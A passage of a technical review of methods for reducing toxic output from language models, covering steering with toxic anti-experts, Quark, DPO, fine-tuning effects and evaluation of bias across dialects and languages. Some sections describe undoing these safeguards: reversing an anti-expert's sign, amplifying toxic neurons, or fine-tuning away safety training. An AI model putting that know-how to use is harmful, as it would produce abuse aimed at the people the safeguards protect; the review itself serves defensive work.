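| Self-debiasing, λ = 50 | 34.7% | 19.2 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 100 | 29.5% | 21.4 |
| Word filter | 44.5% | Not measured |
| Word filter and self-debiasing, λ = 10 | 36.5% | Not measured |

The weakest setting did about as well as banning 403 words, and combining the two worked better than either alone. Human raters judged continuations of 100 of the prompts and found 39.0% of the unsteered ones toxic, compared with 19.7% at λ = 100. Perspective flagged far more text, 69% and 31% respectively, but the share of toxic text fell by roughly half on both measures. The raters found the steered text slightly more fluent, despite its higher perplexity.

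Schick and colleagues argue that simply telling a base model to write politely backfires, because people rarely say that a text is not racist unless it has something to do with racism. *UniDetox* (Lu, Isonuma and colleagues, 2025) later tested such instructions on GPT-2 XL. A long instruction to be respectful and avoid toxic content raised the model's toxicity probability from 0.41 to 0.45, and a short one lowered it only to 0.39. With assistants, however, Kini and colleagues found in their tests that forbidding toxic content in the system prompt reduced it substantially, so a developer using an assistant should try an instruction first.

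Self-debiasing works only if the model can recognise what the introduction describes. When Schick and colleagues asked models whether a text had a given property, such as being a threat, the smallest GPT-2 did no better than chance. GPT-2 XL was right 73% of the time, and the largest model, with 11 billion parameters, was right 87% of the time. Each description also requires an extra run of the model for every token, so guarding against six kinds of offensive text takes seven runs instead of one.

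### Toxic examples from the model itself

A developer who wants a separate anti-expert but has no labelled comments can use the base model to generate the training text. In *Leashing the Inner Demons*, Xu, He and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 Large the 5,000 most toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and collected 130,000 continuations. They fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on these without checking each one for toxicity. The fine-tuned model still produced toxic text, even on ordinary story prompts, where its output had an average Perspective score of 0.59, compared with about 0.21 for GPT-2 Large.

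Xu and colleagues use a cruder steering rule than DExperts does. The program takes the base model's 10, 20 or 40 most likely tokens and chooses among them, weighting each by one divided by its probability under the toxic model. The formula also has a term for the base model's probabilities, but they set it to zero to get the greatest control, so those probabilities don't affect the choice among the candidates. With the anti-expert's probabilities from the earlier table, "fox" and "child" would each get 36% and "rock" 27%, more than the 20% the base model gave it.

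The rule still worked well on average, presumably because a toxic model's probabilities for real candidates often differ by much more than those in the example. With 10 candidates, the average toxicity score on a scale of 0 to 100 fell from 49.2 to 26.1 after toxic prompts and from 21.6 to 14.0 after story prompts. Generation took about 40% longer. Xu and colleagues checked quality only by measuring how varied the words were, which doesn't show whether the text made sense. The steered text was more varied, as one would expect from a rule that often picks the base model's tenth choice over its first. They chose not to use human raters, to spare them the toxic samples.

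They also counted how often the text mentioned minority groups. The share of texts that did fell from 0.151% to 0.082% after toxic prompts, and from 0.030% to 0.014% after story prompts. If each figure comes from 5,000 texts, as the toxicity scores do, the larger drop is from about eight texts to four. The drop is worrying, but the counts are too small to show how large the effect is.

### An anti-expert made of 100 virtual tokens

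A full anti-expert takes up as much memory as the model it is based on. *Parameter-Efficient Detoxification with Contrastive Decoding* (Niu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduces DetoxiGen, a method that needs almost no extra memory. It puts 100 virtual tokens before the prompt. A virtual token is a list of numbers like the one a model uses to represent a real token, but it corresponds to no word. Training adjusts only these numbers, using only toxic comments, until the unchanged base model writes toxic text whenever they are present. For GPT-2 Large, this adds about 128,000 numbers to a model of 774 million parameters.

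The program runs the model with and without the virtual tokens and combines the probabilities instead of the logits:

steered probability ∝ P + α(P − P⁻)

The program replaces results below 0 with 0 and results above 1 with 1, then rescales them to add up to 1. With the probabilities in the first table and the recommended strength of 5, "fox" comes to 1.5, which is cut to 1. "Child" stays at 0.3, and "rock" comes to −0.8, which becomes 0. After rescaling, "fox" has a probability of 77% and "child" 23%, and "rock" can't appear. DExperts would still pick "rock" about once in 200 draws.

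Niu and colleagues report a toxicity probability of 0.115 for GPT-2 Large with DetoxiGen, compared with 0.520 for the unsteered model, a figure from Liu and colleagues' 2021 tests. When Niu and colleagues measured unsteered GPT-2 Large themselves, on 1,000 prompts, it scored 0.400, so the reduction is smaller than it looks. Because the baselines differ, their table can't show that DetoxiGen beats DExperts, which lowered the score from 0.520 to 0.128. Fluency seems to drop only slightly with DetoxiGen, as perplexity rises from 25 to about 28.

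### Tests of DExperts that disagree

Two other groups have run DExperts on GPT-2 Large, with quite different results from the original.

| Test | Conditions | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Non-toxic prompts, 25 samples | 0.520 to 0.128 | 25 to 32 |
| Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *DESTEIN* | Their own selection of prompts, 25 samples | 0.567 to 0.089 | 27 to 74 |
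| *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* | 1,199 challenging prompts, 3 samples | 0.639 to 0.562 | 4.1 to 4.2 |

In the test by Li and colleagues, DExperts removed more toxicity than in the earlier test but damaged fluency much more. Stronger steering or filtering out fewer unlikely tokens would produce that pattern, but the different prompts might too. Perspective, which scores toxicity, had also changed between the two tests.

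DExperts barely worked in the last test, which is more surprising. The prompts were much harder, but that can't be the whole reason, since GeDi reduced toxicity probability to 0.250 on the same prompts. The temperature may matter more. Temperature divides the logits before softmax, and low values concentrate the probability on the most likely token. The test used 0.1, which would turn the base model's 50%, 30% and 20% for "fox", "child" and "rock" into 99.4%, 0.6% and 0.01%. If the program applies the temperature before it cuts the unlikely tokens, only "fox" remains, and the anti-expert can't change the result. The model would also write an insult if that were the most likely word.

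Self-debiasing offers some support for this explanation. Schick and colleagues also used a method that strongly favours the likeliest text, on nearly the same set of prompts, and still halved toxicity. Their program adjusts every token in the vocabulary without first cutting any. A developer who uses a low temperature should therefore make the cut at a normal temperature, or keep a fixed number of candidates, and check how often more than one token remains.

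### Larger and post-trained models

Niu and colleagues also tested DetoxiGen on Meta's Llama 2, in sizes up to 70 billion parameters.

| Base model | Source of the anti-expert | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None | 0.285 | 20 |
| Llama 2 7B | 7B | 0.104 | 23 |
| Llama 2 70B | None | 0.276 | 22 |
| Llama 2 70B | 70B | 0.157 | 27 |
| Llama 2 70B | 7B | 0.157 | 30 |

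The method worked at every size but helped the largest model least. An anti-expert made from the base model itself usually gave the best results, perhaps because the two sets of predictions then differ in little besides toxicity. With GPT-2 XL, for example, toxicity probability was 0.124 with its own anti-expert and 0.230 with one made from the smallest GPT-2. With the 70B model, a smaller anti-expert did as well on this measure, but the text was somewhat less fluent. A 7B anti-expert adds only about a tenth to the computation of a 70B model, so most developers would probably accept the trade-off.

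Lu and colleagues ran the anti-expert-only version of DExperts on three newer base models, with prompts from ToxiGen. They trained each anti-expert on 25,150 examples of hate speech and chose a separate control strength for each model.

| Base model | Strength | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 1.8 | 0.68 to 0.44 | 17 to 28 |
| Falcon-7B | 1.5 | 0.44 to 0.11 | 11 to 29 |
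| LLaMA 2 7B | 1.5 | 0.42 to 0.26 | 9 to 10 |

At the same strength, Falcon lost most of its toxicity and much of its fluency, while LLaMA 2 changed only moderately. GPT-2 XL was even more sensitive to steering. A strength of 1.8 raised its perplexity to 69, so Lu and colleagues had to use 0.1, which lowered its toxicity probability only from 0.41 to 0.37. A developer who changes the base model therefore has to tune the strength again.

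They also steered the chat version of LLaMA 2 7B, which had been through post-training. On prompts about disability, a subject they had left out of the anti-expert's training, toxicity probability fell from 0.26 to 0.18 as measured by Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier. The model's score on a broad knowledge test hardly changed (43.4% before, 43.8% after), but its perplexity rose from 3.8 to 8.6. So steering can still remove some toxicity after post-training, though LLaMA 2's chat version dates from 2023 and the result may not carry over to current assistants.

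### Matching vocabularies

DExperts subtracts one model's logits from another's, token by token, so all the models must divide text into the same tokens. If token 500 is "fox" in one vocabulary and "rain" in the other, the subtraction is meaningless. In practice, the anti-expert has to come from the same family as the base model. Lu and colleagues needed a new anti-expert for each of their four models, and training them took 23.5 hours in total on one graphics processor. That is short compared with pretraining, but a developer has to train another anti-expert after switching to a different model family.

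Niu and colleagues suggest steering only the tokens that the two models' vocabularies share, though they haven't tested this. A slur that is a single token in one vocabulary but three in the other would not be in the shared set, and this would happen often because slurs are rare words.

Lu and colleagues' UniDetox avoids the problem by fine-tuning other models on passages that GPT-2 XL wrote while being steered away from a toxic version of itself. The passages read like ordinary news and blog posts. With the more aggressive of two training settings, LLaMA 2's toxicity probability fell from 0.42 to 0.14, compared with 0.26 for DExperts. But LLaMA 2's score on the knowledge test also dropped, from 41.7% to 36.3%, and its wording became much more repetitive.

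Some of UniDetox's effect may not come from the toxic model. Fine-tuning OPT on text that GPT-2 had written without steering lowered OPT's toxicity probability from 0.68 to 0.48. The same fine-tuning did not lower LLaMA 2's toxicity probability.

### Access to token probabilities

A developer who runs an open-weight model has all the logits, but with a commercial service, the method depends on what the provider returns. In 2021, OpenAI's service gave the probabilities of the 100 most likely tokens at each step, and Liu and colleagues used them to steer Ada, one of the GPT-3 models. They reused the expert and anti-expert they had built from GPT-2, which worked because Ada and GPT-2 had matching vocabularies. Toxicity probability fell from 0.515 to 0.111, as good a result as with full access to GPT-2.

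A shorter list might also work, since Xu and colleagues got large reductions with 10 candidates. But the program has to pick each token itself, add it to the text and have the service continue from there. If the service can't continue a partly written reply, the probabilities can't be used for steering. Even if it can, a 400-token reply takes 400 requests, which is slow and may be expensive if the provider charges for the whole prompt each time.

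Providers differ in what they return and can change it, so a developer should check the current documentation for both features before building on this method. The tokenizer must also be public so that the developer can train a matching anti-expert.

### The extra computation

When the expert and anti-expert are each as large as the base model, each token takes three model runs instead of one. Li and colleagues measured 21.2 seconds for 100 short continuations, compared with 6.1 seconds for GPT-2 Large alone, and all three models had to be held in memory. DetoxiGen solves the memory problem but still runs the base model twice for every token. Small second models are the better choice when speed matters.

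### Keeping a toxic model safe

Anyone who obtains the anti-expert has a program that writes hateful text, and can also use it to make a larger model more toxic by reversing the sign of the control strength. When Xu and colleagues tried this with 40 candidates, the average toxicity score after toxic prompts rose from 47.0 to 59.6. Liu and colleagues warn that people could use such methods to produce extremist material.

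A leaked small anti-expert would give an attacker little, since anyone with a few hundred comments and a graphics processor can make one in minutes. One built from a large, capable model could write far more persuasive abuse. A developer could also copy an anti-expert into a public repository without noticing what it does, because the file may be small. DetoxiGen's virtual tokens, for example, take up less space than a photograph.

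Accidents may be more likely than theft of the toxic model. A misplaced minus sign in a configuration file would make the safeguard promote insults, and the text would still be fluent enough to pass ordinary quality checks. The program should reject a negative steering strength, and a developer should run a few known prompts after every change to confirm that toxicity goes down. Self-debiasing has no separate toxic model to steal, but a sign error in its formula would have the same effect.

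## Training the model on the classifier's scores

Steering and output filtering require running a second model on every reply. A developer can instead use the second model's scores to train the base model further, changing its weights so that it writes offensive text less often on its own.

Training on the classifier's scores uses reinforcement learning, because no simple calculation links a small change in a weight to a change in the score, as one does for prediction loss. The classifier scores a finished text, and the model drew each word at random. In reinforcement learning, the model writes a text, the classifier's score serves as a reward, and training makes text with a high reward more likely. A widely used method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), relies on an additional network to keep training stable, which often doubles the number of weights to train.

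### Quark's procedure

*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) uses the classifier's scores in ordinary language-model training. The researchers started with GPT-2 Large and 85,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts.

1. The model writes a continuation of each prompt, Perspective scores it, and the program adds it to a pool.
2. The program sorts the pool by score and cuts it into five equal groups. Each group has its own label, a special token.
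3. The model trains on continuations from all five groups, with the group's label in front of the prompt, so it learns what text under each label looks like.
4. The model writes new continuations with the least toxic group's label in front of each prompt, and the program adds them to the pool.

Steps 2 to 4 then repeat. The new text tends to be less toxic than the old, so the best group keeps improving. After training, the developer puts the best label in front of every prompt.

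In step 3, training tries to maximise

ln P(continuation | prompt, label) − β × drift

where drift is the sum, over all positions in the continuation, of

Σ P₀(w) ln [P₀(w) / P(w)]

P₀(w) is the original model's probability for word w, and P(w) is the new model's. Suppose the original model gives "fox", "child" and "rock" probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and training changes them to 0.7, 0.28 and 0.02. The drift is 0.31. Cutting "rock" further, to 0.002, and sharing the difference between the other two words raises the drift to about 0.76. The penalty on drift keeps growing as a word's probability approaches zero, so this kind of training makes an insult rare but doesn't rule it out.

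Removing the penalty had only a small effect. Toxicity probability fell from 0.035 to 0.031, and perplexity rose from 12.7 to 13.3. Training on all five groups did more to keep the text fluent and varied. When Lu and colleagues trained only on the best group, toxicity probability fell to 0.014, but perplexity rose to 21.9 and the share of distinct word pairs dropped from 0.79 to 0.43.

### Quark compared with steering

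The table gives toxicity probability after non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and after story prompts, which weren't used in Quark's training. The last two columns show how often people picked Quark's sample, or the other method's, as the less toxic of a pair generated from RealToxicityPrompts.

| Method | RealToxicityPrompts | Story prompts | Quark less toxic | Other less toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
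| GPT-2 Large | 0.520 | 0.610 | 21% | 7% |
| PPLM | 0.518 | 0.590 | 20% | 8% |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 0.050 | 15% | 6% |
| DExperts | 0.128 | 0.156 | 14% | 10% |
| Further pretraining on clean text | 0.360 | 0.363 | 12% | 12% |
| PPO | 0.044 | 0.048 | 12% | 12% |
| Quark | 0.035 | 0.018 | n/a | n/a |

Quark has the lowest scores, but the comparison is biased in its favor. Only Quark and PPO used Perspective's scores as the training reward, and Perspective also supplied the test scores. Lu and colleagues also copied the other methods' figures from the 2021 DExperts study, and later changes to Perspective roughly halved unsteered GPT-2's score.

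The paper's perplexities, 12.5 for Quark and 32.4 for DExperts, also mix old and new measurements, as Deng and Raffel's did, so they exaggerate the difference between the two methods. When each method is compared with unsteered GPT-2 from the same set of measurements, Quark raises perplexity by about 10% and DExperts by a little under 30%.

The human ratings are therefore the only independent check. Lu and colleagues write that people rated Quark's text less toxic than every alternative, but on RealToxicityPrompts it tied with PPO and with further pretraining on clean text. These ties are weak evidence that the three methods work equally well. A toxicity probability of 0.36 can mean that only about 2% of single samples are toxic, so most pairs would have contained nothing offensive to compare. On story prompts, people favoured Quark over both.

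### Training on pairs

Preference training replaces scores with comparisons. For each prompt, the developer needs a less toxic reply, y⁺, and a more toxic one, y⁻. People can choose between them, or a classifier can score several replies and supply the best and the worst. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then minimises

loss = −ln s(β [ln (P(y⁺) / P₀(y⁺)) − ln (P(y⁻) / P₀(y⁻))])

where s(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)). At the start P equals P₀, and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the polite reply and cuts that of the toxic one to a quarter, the loss with β = 0.1 is 0.59. It would be the same if the polite reply became half as likely and the toxic one a sixteenth as likely, so a falling loss doesn't prove that the model has become more likely to write the good replies.

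How well DPO works depends heavily on the choice of pairs. In the 4chan experiments, Li and colleagues ran DPO on UltraFeedback, a general collection of preferences, and it barely reduced toxicity in the model trained on clean web text.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, made pairs specifically about toxicity by running a steering method in reverse. In each pair, the preferred reply was GPT-2 Medium's ordinary continuation of a Wikipedia sentence, and the rejected one came from the same model when PPLM was used to push it towards toxic text. They made 24,576 pairs but needed only about 6,000 for training. On 1,199 especially provocative prompts, the average Perspective score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, while perplexity rose from 21.7 to 23.3.

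Subtracting a toxicity probe's direction from the last layer's hidden state also steered the model, without any training. This lowered toxicity to 0.245 at nearly the same perplexity, a drop about 85% as large as DPO's.

### What training left in place

Lee and colleagues then looked for what DPO had changed inside the model. Each layer of GPT-2 Medium has 4,096 neurons in its feed-forward block, and each neuron adds something to the hidden state:

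contribution = f(x · k) v

Here x is the current hidden state, k is the neuron's key and v is its value. The function f gives a number near zero or below unless x and k match, so the key determines when the neuron is active and the value determines what it adds. Some values promote offensive words, such as one that made "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant" more likely.

DPO hardly changed the toxic neurons or any other weights. The model learned to bypass these neurons through small changes spread across earlier layers, which shifted the hidden state so that it matched the neurons' keys less often. When the researchers multiplied the keys of just seven toxic neurons by ten, the toxicity score went back up to 0.458, with no loss of fluency.

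This account turned out to be incomplete. Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, tested it in a follow-up, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024). They took four models that hadn't been trained with DPO and set the 256 most toxic neurons in each to the activity they would have after DPO. This reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 Medium, 17% in Mistral 7B, 3% in Llama 3.1 8B and 2.5% in Gemma 2 2B. Most of the reduction in toxicity came from tiny shifts across all the feed-forward neurons, slightly more than half of which pushed away from toxicity while the rest pushed towards it.

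The experiment with seven neurons shows that amplifying them can still make the model produce toxic text, but not that DPO worked mainly by keeping their activations low. Both papers report that DPO barely changed the weights, which is the most important point for a developer.

Yang and colleagues also edited activations directly, without changing the weights. With suitable settings, this reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO in all four models, though the continuations overlapped less with real Wikipedia text. The probe used to make the edits and the classifier used to score the results were both trained on Jigsaw's comments, which probably improved the toxicity scores.

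### What later fine-tuning can undo

If a model can still write insults after training, later training on something else might bring the insults back. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, tested this with Dolly, a dataset of 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers. They fine-tuned six small assistants on it, adjusting only a small set of added weights. The table shows the share of replies that a hate speech classifier flagged, across 2,400 prompts.

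| Model | Pretrained | After the developer's post-training | After Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Gemma 2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Phi-3 mini | Not released | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | Not released | 3.9% | 6.4% |

One pass of training on harmless data removed nearly all of the improvement in Gemma 2 2B. Llama 2 was the exception, perhaps because its relative improvement was the smallest.

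Gemma 2B ended up more toxic than it was before post-training. Uncovering an old tendency can't explain that, so the table doesn't prove the bypass theory. Training on Dolly may also have made the models comply with any prompt. The effect of other people's fine-tuning was hard to guess from its purpose. An "uncensored" version of Llama 2 produced flagged text 10% of the time, while a version of Gemma 2 2B altered to refuse less did so 0.8% of the time.

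Counting refusals won't show how toxic a fine-tuned model's answers are. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes two fine-tuned models that complied with the same request, one with an essentially harmless answer and the other with a very toxic one. Dan and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on a small toxic dataset in one language weakened safety in others, and in which teaching a model a new language was enough to make it refuse less. Anyone who fine-tunes an assistant should therefore measure its toxicity again afterwards, in every language it will use.

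### Choosing between training and steering

Training takes a lot of computation up front but avoids the extra computation that steering adds to every reply. Suppose training takes as much computation as writing 10 million replies. If steering adds 3% to each reply, as Deng and Raffel estimated for a small reward model beside a 65-billion-parameter base model, training uses less computation overall after about 330 million replies. With an anti-expert as large as the base model, that threshold falls to 10 million.

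Steering is easier to change than training. A developer who decides that quoted slurs are acceptable can swap the classifier or lower the control strength the same day. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* points out that a trained safeguard may need retraining whenever the model or the safety target changes. Training can still build in some flexibility. Quark's labels give coarse control over toxicity, since text gets steadily more toxic from the best label to the worst. Anyone with the weights can also choose the worst label, so Lu and colleagues suggest deleting the toxic labels before releasing a model.

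Training requires access to the model's weights or a provider that offers fine-tuning, while most steering methods need only the logits. For open models, training has the advantage that a person who downloads the model can't simply leave out the safeguard, as they could a separate classifier. They can still remove it by fine-tuning the model, perhaps by accident.

I would worry most about the classifier's errors.

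When a model's output is the best of four samples, the classifier can score only four texts too favorably. Training on tens of thousands of scored samples allows far more of these errors, and it stores their effects in the model's weights. If the classifier misses politely worded stereotypes, as Perspective often does, training won't penalize them. If it scores harmless mentions of gay people as offensive, the model may learn to avoid the subject.

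Quark's sorting could make this worse. If 10% of the samples are toxic, they fill only half of the worst of the five groups. The other four contain only text below the threshold, sorted by small differences in score, so a harmless identity term may be enough to put a text in a worse group. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their models inherit Perspective's biases.

A better classifier would help, but newer ones also make many mistakes. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* lists F1 scores of about 83% on one moderation dataset and 80% on another for its two models, which classify text according to a written policy.

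### How developers protect assistants now

The large developers rely mainly on post-training and add separate classifiers outside the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes the company's approach as layers of trained refusals, safety classifiers and later detection of misuse. OpenAI runs its standard safety tests on GPT-6 Astra with the outside safeguards switched off, to check that the model is safe enough by itself. It also measures how often the model refuses harmless requests. Training only for low toxicity could easily make such refusals more common.

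Training no longer relies on a single toxicity score. OpenAI says its main reasoning models learn the company's safety policies directly and reason about them before answering. The separate classifiers still require a lot of computation. As of October 2025, reasoning about safety had taken up to 16% of total computation in some recent launches.

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) shows how the two routes inform each other. When tests or monitoring flag harmful outputs, the company can update the reward models it uses in training or change the system prompt of a model already in use. Its live classifiers are versions of Claude. If one detects a likely attempt to produce spam, for example, the system can add instructions to the prompt. Anthropic calls this "response steering", but it changes what the model reads rather than adjusting the token probabilities directly. Anthropic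 reports that safety instructions in the system prompt also help, for both Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1.

The newest classifiers mostly target dangers other than offensive language. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's announcement that requests flagged for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (copying a model by training on its outputs) go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic probably handles insults mainly through post-training and the system prompt, although the announcement describes these classifiers as an extension of earlier ones, which may cover hate speech.

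## Testing whether a steered model is less offensive and what it lost

To find out what a safeguard does, a developer runs the model with and without it, using the same prompts and sampling settings, and compares the outputs. The prompts should include ordinary requests that the product receives as well as provocative ones. The test should exclude any prompts the developer used to choose the control strength.

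To compare the steered model with the original, the developer first scores both models' outputs for toxicity, using a classifier that was not used in steering or training. People then rate some of the outputs, because two classifiers can make the same mistakes. Perplexity is a rough measure of fluency, and human ratings can be a better one. The way to measure usefulness depends on the product. For a chatbot, the measures include how often it completes a task, how often it refuses a harmless request, and whether its answers stay true when they have to mention something offensive. The developer should break down all these results by dialect, language and the group a text mentions, since a good average can hide a large loss for a small group.

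### Choosing what people read

Suppose a safeguard cuts the share of toxic outputs from 2% to 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, raters would need to read about 2,300 random outputs from each version, nearly all of them harmless. They can read fewer if researchers use a classifier to oversample suspicious outputs and then correct the estimated toxicity rates for the oversampling.

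Take 10,000 outputs, of which 200 score above 0.5. Raters read 100 from each side of that line and find 40 toxic texts among the high scores and one among the low scores. The estimated toxic share of all the outputs is then

(200 × 0.40 + 9,800 × 0.01) / 10,000 = 1.8%

More than half of that estimate comes from a single low-scoring text. If raters had missed it, the estimate would have been 0.8%. Raters should therefore read many more low-scoring texts than high-scoring ones, which also gives them a chance to find insults the classifier misses.

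Welbl and colleagues used a weighted design of this kind to check their detoxified models. At least three raters from a pool of 49 judged each of the 300 outputs per model version. They saw the prompt but judged only what the continuation added. For example, if a prompt calls a fictional ethnic group stupid and the model then praises the group's folk songs, the continuation counts as harmless.

The researchers also generated up to 100 tokens per output, instead of the usual benchmark's 20, and dropped any unfinished sentence at the end. Stopping after 20 tokens can cut a word such as "assembly" after its third letter and trigger the classifier.

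Even with written instructions, the raters often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.49. The instructions didn't settle how to rate sarcasm, quoted abuse or rudeness about Nazis, so a developer should decide such cases before rating begins. Some disagreement will remain under any instructions. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), people disagreed to some extent on 85% of the comments they rated.

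In another design, raters see two outputs and choose the less toxic one. Liu and colleagues tested DExperts this way, with 120 prompts and 960 comparisons, each judged by three people. Choosing between two texts is easier than rating one on a scale, but raters may pick a winner even when both texts are harmless. A method can then win most of its comparisons through trivial differences, so this design can't measure how much offensive text remains.

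In a survey by Welbl and colleagues, 62% of raters said that rating toxic text harmed their well-being more than similar work without such text. The researchers had limited texts with a toxicity score above 0.5 to 30% of the total and let raters switch to other tasks.

### False alarms after detoxification

Average human ratings of toxicity fell roughly in step with Perspective's scores across the data filters, PPLM, the output filter and their combinations.

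High scores were much less reliable. Among outputs that Perspective scored above 0.75, people judged far fewer to be toxic than the scores implied, and the gap grew with stronger detoxification. After the strongest detoxification, most of these outputs were false alarms. The estimate for the strongest combination is rough because only three of its rated samples fell in the top score band.

Many false alarms mentioned a minority group. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of the unfiltered model's outputs and in 4.1% of those that scored above 0.5. Among outputs above 0.5 from the model trained on the most strictly filtered data, the share was 30.2%. The same comparison for "Muslim" showed a rise from 3.9% to 11.7%.

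The share of flagged outputs that contain "gay" can rise even if the filtered model doesn't write about gay people more often. Suppose 1,000 of the unfiltered model's outputs score above 0.5, and 41 of them contain the word. If filtering removes 90% of the others and keeps all 41, the word's share rises from about 4% to 30%. One of the researchers read 50 of the flagged mentions and judged 32% to be false alarms and 34% toxic, with the rest unclear.

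Once most of the remaining flags are false alarms, lowering the score further may only make the model avoid harmless subjects. False alarms make the score too high as a measure of the remaining offensive text, while missed insults make it too low. A developer can't tell which error is larger without reading a sample of the model's output.

Human ratings can also correct an apparent difference between groups. Perspective flagged the filtered model's outputs more often after prompts in African American English than after prompts in White-aligned English. Human raters gave the two sets of outputs average toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.04, respectively, with standard errors about as large as the scores. These ratings did not support the difference Perspective reported, though with only 100 outputs for each dialect, the test could have missed a small one.

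The raters were less good at noticing what the model had lost. They scored the unfiltered model's text 0.98 for being comprehensible and the most heavily filtered model's text 0.97, even though the strict filter had made the model much worse at predicting a passage's last word. A much less capable model can still write fluent text, so usefulness has to be tested separately.

### What detoxification does to minority voices

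Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested four methods on the medium-sized GPT-2: further training on harmless comments, PPLM, GeDi, and an output filter that returned the least toxic of ten samples. All four methods relied on labelled comments from Civil Comments.

The researchers first measured perplexity on harmless tweets. One set was in African American English, and another said the same things in White-aligned English, so a difference in subject couldn't explain the results. A third set was 1,000 tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

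PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the White-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on those that mentioned minorities. Without steering, GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on African American English as on White-aligned English. As the researchers increased GeDi's control strength, that ratio rose to almost 400. At that strength, the model gave the typical next token in an African American English tweet about 1/400 of the probability it gave one in a White-aligned tweet.

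That ratio exaggerates what a user would notice. Perplexity rises without limit as a word's probability approaches zero, and GeDi pushes the probabilities of many words close to zero. At GeDi's recommended strength of 30, perplexity was nearly infinite, so Xu and colleagues used a strength of 0.3 for their main comparison.

Each model also continued 50 tweet openings in each dialect, and three crowdworkers compared each continuation with one from unsteered GPT-2. All four methods made the text less toxic. However, more than 80% of the workers found GeDi's text less relevant to the prompt, and every method except further training made the text less fluent.

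Quality was even lower after prompts in African American English. Workers preferred GeDi's text for relevance only half as often as they did after White-aligned prompts. One of its continuations read "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u".

Xu and colleagues blame the training labels, which link the dialect and identity terms with toxicity. Part of the damage arose simply because the methods were trained on forum comments and tested on tweets. That could lower quality in both dialects, but it doesn't obviously explain why it fell more in one. The evidence on identity terms is weaker than the evidence on dialect, because the tweets containing those terms had no matching set without them.

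Microsoft's Zo chatbot had already shown the problem with identity terms. It could discuss Christianity but not Islam, according to a report that Xu and colleagues cite.

### Replies to the findings on bias

If biased labels cause the damage, a less biased classifier should reduce it. Rebalancing methods from Jigsaw and others help with particular identity terms but leave many errors uncorrected. Xu and colleagues describe the best debiasing methods as far from perfect.

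A developer can at least check a classifier for obvious failures before steering with it. Slides by Jigsaw give the example "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today", a harmless sentence that a naively trained model scored at 0.82 for toxicity. It takes little time to write and score a few hundred such sentences covering the groups and dialects that matter to the product.

Another reply is to steer for fairness as well as low toxicity. In *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization*, Yang, Yi and colleagues (2022) make small temporary changes to the base model while it writes. PPLM's classifier supplies one signal for these changes, and a second signal pushes the model towards words that aren't tied more closely to one gender than the other. If a language model gives the finished text too low a probability, the program starts again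 and changes fewer layers.

The test used 175 prompts that mention a man or a woman, plus a copy of each with the gender swapped. The last two columns show how much the results differed between the two versions.

| Method | Toxicity probability | Gap in perplexity | Gap in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 71.4% | 5.5 | 20.6 points |
| PPLM | 70.9% | 10.5 | 27.4 points |
| DExperts | 19.7% | 6.3 | 20.0 points |
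| Joint method | 10.0% | 3.1 | 15.4 points |

Detoxification doesn't have to widen the gap between groups, at least for men and women on a small set of prompts. Yang and colleagues conclude that detoxifying makes bias worse, but their table supports this for PPLM and not for DExperts, which removed nearly three quarters of the measured toxicity and left both gaps almost unchanged. The joint method did better still, but it took 0.70 seconds per token, compared with 0.05 for GPT-2 alone.

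It also matters whether a model has trouble writing a dialect or understanding it. A bank's chatbot can reasonably reply to everyone in standard English, but it has to understand a customer who writes in African American English. Perplexity on tweets doesn't separate these abilities. A better test for such a product is to ask the same questions in both dialects and compare how many answers are correct.

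### Comparing languages

Results in one language are weak evidence about another. Lee's *Uncovering a German Toxic Language Bias in Google's AI Tool* describes a study presented in 2025 in which Perspective rated German text as more toxic than identical content in English. The error ran the other way in a Hindi test cited by Hartmann and colleagues, where an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97. Using a single threshold would therefore overstate the toxicity of a German chatbot and understate that of a Hindi one.

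Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five open systems, including two current multilingual guard models, on hateful texts and similar but harmless ones in 11 languages. In 51 of the 55 system-language pairs, the system was worse than an individual native speaker at telling the two kinds of text apart. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters.

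Sabadin and colleagues warn against reporting only false alarms. A classifier that recognises almost nothing in a language will seldom flag harmless text in it, so speakers of that language may appear to get the fairest treatment even though the classifier misses most of the abuse aimed at them. The developer needs the rates of both false alarms and missed abuse for every language.

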